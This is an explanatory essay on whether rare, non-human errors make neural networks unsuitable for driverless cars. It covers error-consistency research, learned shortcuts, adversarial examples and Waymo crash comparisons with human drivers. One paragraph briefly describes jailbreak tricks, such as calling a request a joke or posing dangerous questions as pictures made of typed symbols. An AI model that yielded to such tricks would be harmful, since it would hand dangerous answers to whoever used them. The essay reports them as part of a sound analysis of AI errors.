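# Whether rare but strange errors make neural networks unsuitable for driving and other safety-critical tasks

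## The argument and its premises

A neural network is a computer program that learns its behaviour from examples, rather than following rules that somebody wrote, and stores it as numerical weights. Companies use neural networks to translate text, recognise objects and drive cars. On some tasks the networks make fewer mistakes than people, but a few of their mistakes are ones no competent person would make. Some critics argue that these rare, odd mistakes make neural networks unsuitable for safety-critical tasks, in which an error can kill or seriously injure someone. The main test case is the driverless car, which already carries passengers on public roads.

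An early version of the argument appeared in April 2017 on Language Log, a linguists' blog. Google Translate had by then moved to a neural network, and people had begun feeding it nonsense. Language Log's *A long short-term memory of Gertrude Stein* lists Google Translate's English output for a meaningless pair of Thai characters repeated different numbers of times. Two copies of the pair produced "What", ten produced "This is how it is", and every count from 18 to 24 produced "This is how it is supposed to be." The wording changed again at 25, and beyond that the sentences grew longer and less coherent.

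The linguist Geoffrey Pullum took this as a warning about self-driving cars. In comments that a colleague, Mark Liberman, posted in Language Log's *Electric sheep*, Pullum wrote that ordinary people expect an automatic translator to fail as a human translator does, by choosing the wrong sense from a dictionary or missing an idiom. (A reader supplied an example: Google Translate turned "La plume de ma tante" into "My aunt's feather" instead of the stock translation, which has "pen".) Errors of this kind don't explain the Thai sentences. Pullum thought that someone who saw only the system's French might agree to ride in a self-driving car "programmed by the same people", but that anyone who had seen what the system did with repeated syllables would refuse, and "wouldn't want to be in a parking lot where it was driving around".

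Keith M Ellis, a commenter, also expected strange errors but thought self-driving cars would still cut collisions drastically, even at their 2017 stage of development, because driving is a far more limited and regular problem than language and people are bad at it. Ellis made this guess before the crash figures were available. Ellis expected the remaining failures to include "extremely non-human failure modes that will greatly unsettle us", and thought this unease would be the real barrier. Another commenter, Gwen Katz, admitted to feeling that unease but called it irrational.

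A commenter who signed as ajay pointed out that a man had just driven into a crowd of pedestrians nearby, apparently because he believed that an invisible being in the sky had ordered it. Ajay found that "extremely human failure mode fairly unsettling as well". Ellis agreed, and said people react differently to failures of technology because they expect it to be completely reliable, whereas they half expect other people to fail catastrophically. The dispute outlasted the software that started it. In December 2025, Schneier on Security's *AI vs. Human Drivers* presented a neurosurgeon's case for driverless cars, based on the toll of ordinary crashes, alongside an author's objection that statistical arguments do not excuse deaths during trials.

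The sharpest objection in the 2017 thread came from jick, who paraphrased Pullum as saying "I don't understand how X works, therefore it is dangerous", then saying the same about Y and concluding that X and Y must be equivalent. The objection is fair, because failing to understand two systems does not show that they are alike, and how a translation program handles gibberish is not direct evidence of how a car will behave in traffic. Sean M answered that Pullum was reasoning about the systems' makers. If their work in a field you can judge looks solid but breaks when you look for failures, their work in a field you can't judge is probably about as flawed. Sean M conceded that this is only a rule of thumb, and that any decent evidence about the cars themselves would override it.

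### What the networks do in a driverless car

Self-driving cars and machine translators both contain neural networks, which Eerke Boiten's *Does current AI represent a dead end* describes in plain terms. A neural network consists of many small units. Each unit takes in numbers, weights them, and turns the results into an output by a fixed formula. Training means adjusting the weights until the outputs on a set of examples are good enough. An engineer who inspects the finished weights will not find a rule such as "stop for pedestrians", which is much of the reason the errors are hard to anticipate.

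The word "self-driving" also covers two different products. A driverless car drives itself with nobody at the wheel ready to take over. Driver assistance steers and brakes while a person at the wheel supervises it. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, describes driver assistance as "You Drive, You Monitor" and driverless cars as "System Drives, You Ride". *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems and Automated Driving Systems*, from the US accident investigator NTSB, stresses that a person must supervise partial automation constantly. The industry standard, SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), makes its main distinction between systems that perform the complete driving task and those that don't. The first category is slightly wider than "driverless", because its lowest level still requires a person to be available to take over on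 request.

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes how the company's driverless cars work. One network combines the signals from cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light) to pick out the objects around the car. Another, which Waymo trained using Google's general-purpose Gemini model, interprets rare scenes. If a vehicle is on fire ahead and the lane beside it is clear, this network can prompt the car to take another route. A third component uses the results of both to predict how other road users will move and to generate a path. The car therefore relies on learned behaviour for recognition, prediction and much of its planning.

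Other parts of the system exist to catch the networks' mistakes or make up for what they miss. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes overlapping sensors, so that radar can still detect what heavy rain hides from a camera, and a detailed map as another input. It also describes a separate layer that checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic law. Waymo calls this layer independent but also "AI-based", so it is not a short conventional program. Some engineers would separate the components more strictly. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) recommends isolating learned components from safety-critical software, so that an attack on the learned part cannot spread to the rest.

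Waymo's rivals Tesla, Wayve and Waabi are taking a different approach, according to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026). They are developing "end-to-end" systems, in which neural networks turn raw sensor data directly into steering commands. Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs Waymo's onboard software, told Axios that pure end-to-end systems could not meet the company's safety standard at the scale it operates. Waymo has an interest in saying so, since a demanding standard favours the company with the longest record.

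These design choices bear on the argument because a network's error causes a crash only if the rest of the system fails to catch it. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report by a committee of US experts, compares an image classifier's accuracy of 97 per cent, a figure from a 2019 paper, with a common requirement that a safety-critical system err no more than once in a billion. The committee says no existing training method closes that gap, so engineers have to build a dependable system from parts that are individually much less dependable. The comparison is loose, since the classifier labels one still photograph at a time while a car's sensors register the same pedestrian repeatedly. But it shows why the claims that the network is unreliable and that the car is unreliable need separate evidence.

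A commenter on Language Log's *Your gigantic crocodile!* (2017) insisted that machine translation and self-driving technology had "almost zero relation to each other". That is harder to maintain now that Google Translate uses Gemini for text, as it has since December 2025 (Yao, 2025, *Bringing state-of-the-art Gemini translation capabilities to Google Translate*), because Gemini also had a part in training Waymo's cars. Newer language models have their own trouble with repetition. *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (Yona, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) explains why some models drift into unrelated text when asked to repeat a single word, and presents a fix. The connection through Gemini makes shared weaknesses more plausible, but a good version of the argument should not rely on it, because it does not show how a car will fail.

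### The premises

Without the analogy, the argument consists of four claims about the network doing the task. "Error rate" here means errors per unit of use, such as crashes per million miles or wrong answers per hundred questions.

1. The network has a lower error rate than people do.
2. Some of its errors differ in kind from human errors: a competent person in the same situation would rarely make them, and observers would not expect them.
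3. Errors of that kind are hard to foresee, and therefore hard to guard against.
4. In driving, unlike in translation, nobody can correct the error before it does harm.

Therefore a low error rate is not enough, and the network is unsuitable for the task.

Premise 1 is a concession that Ellis made and Pullum did not. The argument is only interesting with this concession, because the case against a network that erred more often than people would be simple. Premise 2 applies Pullum's observation about the Thai sentences to driving. By itself it does not count against neural networks, because an error can be bizarre but trivial, and "My aunt's feather" could mislead a reader more than obvious nonsense would.

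The argument depends mostly on premise 3, and the translation episode gives evidence both for and against it. Liberman thought that a filter for sufficiently unlikely input would stop most of the odd output, and by 8 May 2017 somebody at Google had apparently added simple protections of that sort. So people could guard against this strange error once they had seen it. But Liberman also warned against assuming that ordinary-looking input was safe, and a reader's comment under Language Log's *AI hallucinations* (2018) supports this warning. It reports that a normal Hungarian sentence about vizslas, a breed of dog, which a filter for gibberish would have let through, came back as "Aquariums are aristocrats of the dog world."

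The engineer Missy Cummings, a former senior safety adviser at NHTSA, asserted premise 3 for cars in *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks* (IEEE Spectrum, 2023). Cummings wrote that developers cannot model every possibility on the road, so the ways the networks fail are "extremely hard to predict". *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (2026) also lists rare and unseen driving situations among the open problems for networks that perceive the road. Neither source shows that the resulting errors cannot be contained, and Waymo built its checking layer on the assumption that a check can stop a bad path even if nobody foresaw its cause.

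Premise 4 concerns how driving differs from translation. Someone who gets "This is how it is supposed to be" from a row of repeated characters can ignore it and type something else, though a reader who doesn't know Thai may miss a subtler error. Thirumalai made the same point from inside the industry, saying that even the best models still hallucinate, producing fluent output with no basis in the input, and that in a moving car "there is no click reboot or reload or refresh". The premise applies better to driverless cars than to driver assistance, where a person is supposed to be watching, though whether that person can react in time is an empirical question.

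### A weak conclusion and a strong one

The argument's conclusion combines two claims that need to be separated. The weaker claim is that a low error rate is not enough evidence that a system is safe, so anyone approving it needs to know more. The stronger claim is that nobody should use neural networks for safety-critical tasks at all.

Many specialists hold the weak conclusion. The National Academies found that current learned components rest on statistical assumptions that "discount rare events", and that general performance measures are usually not enough to judge safety. Part of the reason, which applies whether or not the errors are strange, is that the committee defines risk by both how often harm occurs and how severe it is, and a count of errors leaves out severity. Cummings is alarmed about unpredictable failures but also reaches only the weak conclusion. Cummings calls for much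 stricter oversight and says that demanding a ban would be irresponsible.

The strong conclusion does not follow from the four premises alone. Suppose that a driverless car killed one person per billion miles, always in some baffling way, and that human drivers on the same roads killed ten in familiar ways. All four premises could be true of that car, and replacing the human drivers with it would still save nine lives out of ten. A critic who wants to keep it off the road needs a further premise. The critic could deny that the measured rate will hold in conditions the car has not yet met. Pullum had this worry, because good French had given no hint of how the Thai would turn out. The critic could also argue that a baffling death is worse than an ordinary one. Ellis predicted that people would react as if it were, which is not the same as saying that they would be right.

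Boiten, a professor of cyber security at De Montfort University, defends something close to the strong conclusion, on the grounds that testing cannot provide enough evidence that a neural network is reliable. Engineers normally gain confidence in a large program by checking its parts separately and then checking how they fit together. Boiten argues that a neural network has no parts that correspond to its functions, so engineers can only test it as a whole, and those tests can cover only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. Retraining to fix one fault may also introduce others that nobody notices. Boiten concludes that engineers have a professional responsibility to keep current systems out of "any serious application".

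This reasoning is strongest against a single network that turns camera images directly into steering commands. It applies less clearly to Waymo's design, whose components, according to the company, pass each other explicit descriptions of objects and roads, partly so that other software can check them. Boiten also accepts a network as a component of a larger system if its scope is limited and the system can reliably detect and manage its errors. Waymo would say that its checking layer does this. But that layer also relies on AI, so a critic can fairly ask for evidence that it catches the errors that matter.

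## What makes an error strange, and why neural networks make such errors

Whether a checking layer can stop a network's error depends partly on what is odd about the error. People who call a mistake strange may mean that no person would have made it, that nobody could have predicted it, that nobody can explain it afterwards, that the system made it with complete confidence, or that it was very bad. The sentences Google Translate produced from repeated Thai characters had several of these properties together, which makes it tempting to treat them as one. But an error can have any one of them without the other four:

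- An error can be unlike a human one and nothing worse. Jiang, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *A Rigorous Behavior Assessment of CNNs Using a Data-Domain Sampling Regime*, trained networks to judge from a bar chart how large one bar was relative to another. The networks could beat people at this and erred differently from them, but their errors simply grew as the test charts moved away from the training charts. Such errors are small, predictable and easy to explain, and the networks returned a bare number with no confidence attached.
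- An error can be hard to predict and otherwise ordinary. Anyone who adds up enough long columns of figures will slip, and nobody can say on which line. A forgotten carry explains it, most people distrust their sum enough to check it, and little hangs on the result.
- An error can be hard to explain though everyone expects it. Some adults have always mixed up left and right. Their friends know it, plenty of others do the same, they hesitate before they answer, and it seldom matters, yet few of them could say why it happens.
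- An error can be confident and harmless. Many people are certain that Sydney is the capital of Australia. It is an easy mistake to foresee and to explain, since Sydney is the largest city.
- An error can be severe and perfectly familiar. A driver who falls asleep after a night without rest may kill someone. Everybody can see that coming and understands how it happens, and a sleeping driver is not confident of anything.

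In a safety-critical task, an error is dangerous when it is both severe and hard to predict, whether a person or a machine makes it. An error's being unlike human errors matters less directly, because the precautions around dangerous work developed in response to the mistakes people make and may miss others.

### Precautions built for human mistakes

Schneier and Sanders (2025), in *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*, argue that safeguards against human mistakes work because people know roughly when other people will go wrong. For example, casinos rotate their dealers because people make mistakes after too long at one task, and hospital staff write on the limb to be operated on and count the instruments afterwards. Human mistakes cluster at the edges of someone's knowledge, so a person who gets one calculus problem wrong will probably get the next one wrong too. Someone who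 can't do calculus will often say so. People also make more mistakes when they are tired or distracted.

Schneier and Sanders think that large language models, the networks that generate text in systems such as ChatGPT, break these patterns. They say a model's errors occur at seemingly random times and on any topic, and are worded as confidently as its correct answers. A model might be as likely to get a calculus question wrong as to produce the claim that cabbages eat goats. Someone who uses a model for business advice therefore needs to check more than whether it handles the difficult part of the problem, because it may be wrong about what money is.

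The article also lists errors that are more human than they first appear. Rewording a question can change a model's answer, but pollsters see the same effect in people. Some models guess familiar place names such as "America" when asked about somewhere obscure, much as people give the first answer that comes to mind. Some lose track of material in the middle of a long document. Several of the tricks that get a model to break its rules, such as claiming that a request is only a joke, resemble tricks that people use on each other. Other tricks would not fool a person. For example, one group got a model to answer dangerous questions by posing them in pictures made of typed symbols. The article gives examples but no counts, so its claim that the errors do not cluster is a hypothesis that others have had to test.

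The computer scientists Baeza-Yates and Estévez-Almenzar use a narrower term, "non-human errors". *Improving Model Safety by Targeted Error Correction* (Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates, 2026) describes these as decisions that defy common sense, such as confidently labelling a dog as a cat. Confusing a husky with a malamute, by contrast, is a human-like error. The paper counts some fatal failures on the road as non-human errors, including a car's failure to recognise a white truck against a cloudy sky.

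In their medical tests, they counted any confusion of malignant with benign tissue as a non-human error, though they concede that people make some of these errors too. Mistaking a melanoma for a harmless mole is a grave error, but it is one a dermatologist could make, so the label in those tests measures severity rather than strangeness. The tests are still useful, but they provide little evidence about whether networks fail in ways that people don't.

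### Measuring whether two observers err alike

Error rates can't settle that question either, because two observers might each miss ten questions in a hundred without missing a single one in common. Researchers use error consistency, written κ, to find out how far the mistakes coincide. They count two observers as agreeing on a case when both are right or both are wrong, and then compute

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

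A κ of 1 means that the two err on exactly the same cases, a κ of 0 means that their errors coincide as often as expected by chance, and a negative κ means that they coincide less often.

Suppose a person and a network each label 1,000 images and each get 90 per cent right, with 30 of their errors on the same images. Each then makes 70 errors that the other doesn't, so one is right and the other wrong on 140 images. They are both right or both wrong on the other 860, so their observed agreement is 0.86. If their errors were independent, both would be right on 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 of the images and both wrong on 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, so their chance agreement is 0.82. κ is therefore (0.86 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.22.

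These two observers would share ten errors by chance alone. They share thirty, but 70 per cent of each observer's errors are not shared. At the same accuracy, a κ of 0.4 would mean about 46 shared errors out of 100, and a κ of 0.63 about 67.

κ has blind spots. If a blurred photograph of a dog leads a person to answer "cat" and a network to return "teapot", κ counts the two as agreeing, because both were wrong. It also ignores how bad an error is, and it becomes unreliable when errors are few. For that reason researchers usually compare people and networks on images that are hard for both.

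In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) tried to create images that are unfamiliar even to networks trained on huge collections from the web. Older tests used blur and noise, which are already common in those collections, so the researchers invented six distortions that hardly occur online. One rebuilds a photograph out of tiles cut from other photographs, another scatters stickers over it, and another alters the brightness in a checkerboard pattern. Nineteen people in a darkened laboratory looked at each image for two and a half seconds and then chose one of 16 categories, for 11,400 trials in all. The researchers ran 58 vision models on the same task.

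The best network averaged 67.5 per cent correct across the distortions, against 55.2 per cent for the best person and 47.0 per cent for the average person. People did about as well as the networks on the mosaics but far worse when shapes or stickers covered the object. κ between networks and people ranged from 0.15 to 0.45 (elsewhere the paper gives 0 to 0.4), about the same as for older networks on other images. So although the networks were now more accurate than people, their mistakes had not become more like people's.

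Only one person saw each image, so the experiment can't show how much two people would have agreed with each other. That matters because a κ of 0.4 means something different if two people reach 0.9 than if they reach 0.5.

*HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes such a comparison, using 960 questions about images put to people and to 20 models. When people read the question first and looked for as long as they liked, κ between one person and the majority of the others was 0.63. The highest κ between any model and the majority of people was about 0.4. But when people saw each image for only 80 milliseconds, κ between one person and the rest fell to 0.37, so people's errors also become less alike when they have little information.

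Kang and colleagues found that, of 518 questions that people got right with unlimited viewing, only two were answered wrongly by nine or more of the eleven strongest models. Most of the errors that a model makes and people don't are specific to that model. This helps somewhat in designing a check, since a different model would often have got the answer right.

In the same experiment, whether networks made fewer errors than people depended on how long people could look at the image. Thirteen of the 20 models beat people who had only a glimpse, but only six beat people who could take their time.

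Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, asked how the resemblance between human and machine errors changes as images get harder. They reanalysed an existing dataset in which four people labelled photographs under each of 65 combinations of distortion type and strength. They ordered the combinations by how far human accuracy dropped, so their scale measures difficulty for people, not distance from any network's training data. With moderate distortion, people tended to fail on the same images as each other and often chose the same wrong label. As the distortion increased, their errors agreed less, and at the most severe levels they were guessing.

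As distortion increased, how closely networks' errors matched people's depended on the type of network. Under moderate distortion, convolutional networks, an older design that analyzes an image starting from small patches, erred more like people than vision transformers did, even though the transformers were often more accurate. Under severe distortion, the transformers erred more like people, and with heavy blur or noise, κ between convolutional networks and people was close to zero. Models trained on both images and text stayed closest to people throughout, but no model came close to agreeing with people as much as people agreed with each other.

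Most of the networks in that comparison predate current systems, so the ranking of designs may not last. The reversal matters more for the argument about safety, because a network that makes humanlike mistakes in mild conditions could make less humanlike ones in bad conditions, and testing only in mild conditions would not reveal the change.

### Failing at easy things

Distorted photographs are hard for people too, but the errors that alarm observers most are failures on easy questions. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) collected 544 such questions. One is to count the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them, and another is to name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The questions come in families of four close variants, and the researchers tested 18 current models on them.

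The five best models got 96 to 98 per cent right on a single try, and they could produce at least one correct answer in every family of close variants. When they had to succeed consistently across the variants, their average fell to 85.8 per cent. That is a problem for anyone who needs the right answer every time, although part of the drop is to be expected. A model that is right 97 per cent of the time would get four in a row right only about 89 per cent of the time if its errors were independent.

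Kelly and colleagues collected strange errors on purpose. They kept a starting question only if at least one of five models had already got it wrong in four attempts and a failure would look absurd. These figures therefore do not measure how often a model fails on an easy question picked at random. *HumanSightBench* (2026) tested a range of models on 2,876 visual questions that people find easy and also found consistent weaknesses, so the pattern does not come from one set of questions.

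The errors on the exam clustered, which counts against Schneier and Sanders. Visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of the wrong answers. However, a person's errors would cluster in different places, and it is still hard to predict which attempt will fail.

How hard such errors are to foresee depends partly on who is predicting them. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024) studied how people infer from one of a model's answers what else it can do. One participant explained, "This question is just math, it should know". That inference is fair for a person but fails for models that reach gold-medal level in a world programming final and still miscount coffee mugs. Someone who predicts from the model's record of errors, rather than from what a clever person could do, will make better predictions, but only about the kinds of question in the record.

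Other evidence suggests that people and models make some of the same strange errors. In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, Studdiford and Lupyan (2026) gave 142 people and 46 language models short problems about everyday situations. If soup is on the stove and Ali turns the stove on, both people and models nearly always say that the soup gets warmer. If the soup is on the table when Ali turns on the stove, it will get colder, but both often miss this. People averaged only 71 per cent. When the researchers repeated the questions that members of a second group had missed, many made the same mistake again and some defended it, so inattention does not explain the errors.

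Studdiford and Lupyan also cite an earlier finding that people who can state the rule for odd and even numbers still often mistake 798 for an odd number. If a chatbot made the same mistake, some people would take it as proof that machines don't understand numbers.

The kinds of problem that were hard for people were also hard for the models. For Gemma-4-12b, a small model that came closest to the human pattern, the correlation across problem types was 0.89. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) found something similar for problems that require choosing the most likely explanation. People scored 48.7 per cent on items that at least three quarters of the models got wrong, and 84.6 per cent on items that at least three quarters got right.

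These results conflict with the image studies less than they seem to. A correlation between average scores shows that the same things are difficult for people and models, whereas κ compares individual answers, so a high correlation can occur with a modest κ. The tasks also differ, and networks trained on human writing unsurprisingly pick up some human habits of reasoning.

Gemma-4-12b, whose answers resembled people's, got only 61 per cent right, less than the people did. DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.2, the stronger models in the study, scored 90 and 87 per cent, and their answers were less like people's. This agrees with what Li and colleagues found for images. As networks pass human accuracy, they stop making many of the mistakes that people make, so a larger share of their remaining mistakes is unfamiliar to us. This is a fair argument against the hope that strange errors will disappear as error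 rates fall, though it doesn't establish how many there will be.

### Where the errors come from

A neural network can learn to use any cue that reduces its errors on the training examples. Suppose nearly every training photograph of a boat also shows water. Weights that respond to water will then reduce the error about as well as weights that respond to hulls, and nothing in the training procedure favours hulls. Test photographs from the same collection won't reveal which cue the network uses, because they show water too. The error appears only when one cue is present without the other, as when a boat sits on a trailer. Researchers call this reliance on water a learned shortcut.

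Li and colleagues think their best networks took shortcuts. At full strength, the stickers in their experiment covered about 92 per cent of the object on average, yet some networks could still name objects, probably from the strip of background that remained visible. This shortcut helped the networks beat people in the experiment, but a network that relies on the background will do well only until an object appears in an unusual place.

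The same thing happens with text. Nautilus' *Artificial Intelligence Is Already Weirdly Inhuman* (2015) describes an automatic essay grader that gave a perfect score to a nonsense essay by Les Perelman, a former writing professor. The essay had long words and tidy sentences but no argument. These features usually accompany good essays, so the grader had learned a cue that works on students who are trying to write well.

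A related cause is that training pictures cover only some of the ways an object can appear. Most photographs of buses, for example, show them upright, on a road and from a few usual angles. In *Strike (with) a Pose* (2019), Michael Alcorn and colleagues rendered 3D models of familiar objects at unusual angles and found that networks often misidentified objects they had recognised in a normal position. A person who has seen a bus upright has little trouble recognising one lying on its side, which a car might encounter after a crash.

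Adversarial examples are errors that somebody has deliberately searched for. An image network takes in many thousands of numbers, one or more for each point in the picture. Changes too small to notice in any single number can add up to a large change in the output if they all push in the same direction, and anyone with access to the network can calculate that direction. Researchers at Google and elsewhere used this method to alter a picture of a dog so slightly that it still looked like a dog, but a network labelled it an ostrich.

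Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune produced patterns that resemble nothing in particular. A network classified one set of wavy lines as a starfish with at least 99.6 per cent confidence. When Dileep George, who co-founded an AI company, pointed a phone app that used a different network at the pattern, the app also returned "starfish". Clune told Nautilus in 2015 that nobody understood very well why this happened. The mistake was unlike any human error, made with high confidence, and hard to explain at the time, but it was easy to predict after the first demonstration.

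Adversarial examples come from a deliberate search for the worst possible input, so they show that errors exist but not how often anyone will meet them by accident. In *A Case Against Mission-Critical Applications of Machine Learning* (Communications of the ACM, 2019), a letter from Zhi Quan Zhou and Liqun Sun gives a rough idea for one system. They took lidar data that Baidu had published for training its Apollo self-driving software and added ten random points outside the area where the car was driving. In 27 of 1,000 tests, the software then failed to detect an obstacle on the road. In 24 of those 27, just one of the added points was enough to cause the failure, in a frame that normally held more than 100,000 points.

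So about 24 points in 10,000 could hide an obstacle, on data almost identical to the network's training data. Zhou and Sun concluded that the danger is not limited to unfamiliar situations. However, they tested one part of the software on single recorded frames, not a whole car in motion, and the result is seven years old. In a reply, the software engineer David Parnas wrote that the problem extends to any program whose developers do not know its precise behaviour, and that developers of safety-critical products have a duty to know it.

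The last cause is that many networks have to give an answer even when none of the available ones fits. An image classifier usually turns its scores into probabilities that add up to 100 per cent across a fixed list of labels. If the list has no entry for television static, the classifier still divides the full 100 per cent among the labels it has. For one of the patterns that Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune made, the network gave 99.6 per cent to "cheetah". That figure compares "cheetah" with the other labels on the list and does not measure how likely the picture is to show any of them.

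Language models can write "I don't know", but training does little to encourage this if a blank earns no more credit than a wrong answer, because a guess can then only help. *The Shared Word* (2026) compared models and people on Dutch word puzzles and found that both sometimes left a line empty. The best human solver did this when no answer seemed good enough, whereas the models did it when they reached their text limit, mostly after returning to the same few candidates without progress. The models' blanks therefore didn't reflect a judgement about the answer, although they looked the same as the person's.

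### Spotting unfamiliar inputs, and training on more of them

One defence is to detect inputs that the network is likely to get wrong, and then stop or hand over to something else. The simplest detector flags any input for which the network's highest output probability is low. It misses wrong answers that the network gives a high probability, so it would not have flagged the starfish.

Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates tried a subtler method. They trained a second program to detect when an image classifier was probably wrong, using all the probabilities it gave to the possible labels, and a third to predict whether the error was grave, such as confusing malignant with benign. If so, the system switched to the most likely label in the other category. This removed 34.1 per cent of the grave errors on images of skin lesions, 12.6 per cent on images of prostate tissue and 7.7 per cent on photographs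 of pets, where the grave error was confusing cats with dogs. The extra programs took a tenth of a millisecond per image, so speed would not be an obstacle in a car.

That is a real improvement with very little downside, but roughly two thirds of the grave errors remained in the best case. Between a third and a half of the answers the detector flagged were correct. The improvement was smallest on the pet test, where the new photographs came from different sources than the training photographs. Since the detector uses only the first network's output, it will miss an unfamiliar image that happens to produce normal-looking probabilities.

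Training on a wider range of examples has helped more. Image networks used to fail on blurred and noisy images, but networks trained on web collections now handle them well, partly because their training data contains so many. When Li and colleagues trained one network on their own distortions, its accuracy rose from 45.2 to 80.6 per cent on mosaics and from 24.6 to 67.4 per cent on images covered with stickers. Such gains require knowing the distortion in advance. But even before any such training, the best networks matched or beat people on distortions that were almost certainly absent from their training data, which the best networks of ten years ago could not have done.

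Another recent improvement is to give a model more time to reason before it answers. Kelly and colleagues found that this helps much more with text and symbols than with pictures, which makes it less useful for a car, since driving depends on perception.

Jiang, Chao and colleagues found that the choice of training examples matters as well as their number. Networks trained on bar charts spread evenly over the whole range of values gave steadier results than those trained on a random selection, especially when there were few different values to learn from. The bars were between 5 and 85 units tall, so the researchers could list every height and check that the training covered the range, but nobody has a comparable list of the situations a car could meet on a city street.

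## How often driverless cars crash compared with human drivers

Only crash counts and mileage can show whether a car that relies on neural networks crashes less often than a human driver, because tests on bar charts and photographs just show how networks go wrong. Waymo is the only operator that has published enough of both. According to Waymo, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a driver by the end of June 2026, mostly in Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles, and the rest in Austin and Atlanta. The company's latest release, from September 2026, compares their crashes with those that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The approximate counts below are calculated from the rates and differences Waymo gives.

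| Outcome of the crash | Waymo's cars | Human drivers, same distance | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% fewer |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% fewer |

These results are for the whole car, including the remote staff who can advise it in unusual situations, not for any single network inside it. They can therefore support premise 1 only as a claim that the car crashes less often than a person would.

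### How Waymo builds the comparison

Operators of driverless cars must report their crashes to NHTSA under its Standing General Order. Waymo takes its crash counts from these public reports, so outsiders can check them. Waymo had to adapt its data in 2025, when NHTSA stopped requiring reports of many minor crashes. The change has little effect on the table, because operators must still report any crash in which an airbag deploys or someone alleges an injury.

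The human benchmark is the estimated crash rate of human drivers in the same area. Waymo starts with police crash records and state estimates of miles driven in the counties where it operates, counting only passenger vehicles and excluding freeways. It then weights the crash rates to match where its own cars drive, because dense districts have more crashes per mile than quiet ones. Suppose human drivers have six crashes per million miles downtown and two in the suburbs, and Waymo does 80 per cent of its driving downtown and the rest in the suburbs. The benchmark is then 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 2 = 5.2 crashes per million miles, even if most human driving is in the suburbs.

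Waymo also adjusts for crashes that are never reported to the police. NHTSA estimates that 32 per cent of injury crashes go unreported, so Waymo raises the human rate for injury crashes accordingly. The estimate is national and may be wrong for a particular city, but the result doesn't depend heavily on it. Without the correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74 per cent instead of 82. Waymo makes no such correction for crashes that cause serious injuries or set off airbags, so if some of those also go unreported, the comparison understates the human rate.

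The human benchmark also has to count vehicles in crashes rather than crashes, because Waymo's figures record how often one of its cars is in a crash. If two human drivers each travel 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. Nationally, the human rate is 1.9 per million miles if you count crashes and 3.3 if you count vehicles, so using the lower rate makes driverless cars look much worse by comparison than they are.

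Waymo counts crashes regardless of who was at fault. The company therefore doesn't have to judge its own responsibility, but the crash rate is not strictly an error rate, since a car hit from behind at a red light may have made no error. The count includes only crashes involving contact with the Waymo, which matters for strange errors. If the car stopped for no reason and two drivers behind it collided with each other, the total would not change. Police records treat human drivers in the same way, so the comparison is fair, but it leaves out harm of this kind.

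### Who has checked the figures

Waymo's researchers developed the method and published it in a peer-reviewed journal. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) applied it to 56.7 million miles and found that the reduction was largest for collisions between vehicles at intersections. An earlier analysis by the same group, of 7.1 million miles, had found 80 per cent fewer injury crashes. That figure has barely changed since, and was 82 per cent in Waymo's release for the period to December 2025 and in the two releases after it.

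This stability is less impressive than it looks, because each release includes all the miles in the one before, so the total could hide a bad recent quarter. Subtracting one release from the next gives a better measure of recent performance. Waymo's *From the road* (2026) covered more than 220 million miles to the end of March and estimated 47 fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries, a reduction of 94 per cent, which implies 50 expected crashes and three observed. Three months and about 50 million miles later, the expected number had risen to 58 and the observed number was still three.

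That quarter's count of three serious crashes may still rise, because Waymo classifies a crash as serious only after it has obtained the police report, and marks it "unknown" until then. The count is also small, so by the usual statistical method it is compatible with a long-run average of anything from about 0.6 to 8.8 crashes over this distance. Even 8.8 would be 85 per cent below the 58 expected of human drivers.

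The insurance company Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared claims for damage or injury to other people over 25.3 million driverless miles with claims against human drivers in the same areas. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026) reports that Waymo had nine property damage claims, 88 per cent fewer than the human benchmark, and two injury claims, 92 per cent fewer. Claims don't depend on whether anyone called the police, and they are closer to a measure of fault because people claim against the party they hold responsible. Compared with human drivers of recent cars, which have better safety equipment, Waymo still had 86 per cent fewer property claims and 90 per cent fewer injury claims, so the newness of its cars explains very little of the difference. However, two injury claims are too few to give a precise percentage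 for injuries.

The most independent check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American motor insurers. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the crash reports that driverless car companies had filed with NHTSA from 2021 to 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police about each crash. This method avoided the need to estimate how many crashes human drivers fail to report. After removing duplicates, crashes off public roads and cases in which a person was driving, they had 736 crashes. They judged only 22 per cent of these worth reporting to the police, even counting every "maybe" as a yes.

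Waymo's cars were involved in 64 of the reportable crashes while driving themselves, over about 50 million miles. That is 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68 per cent fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers. The rate of crashes with injuries was 81 per cent lower, close to Waymo's own figure.

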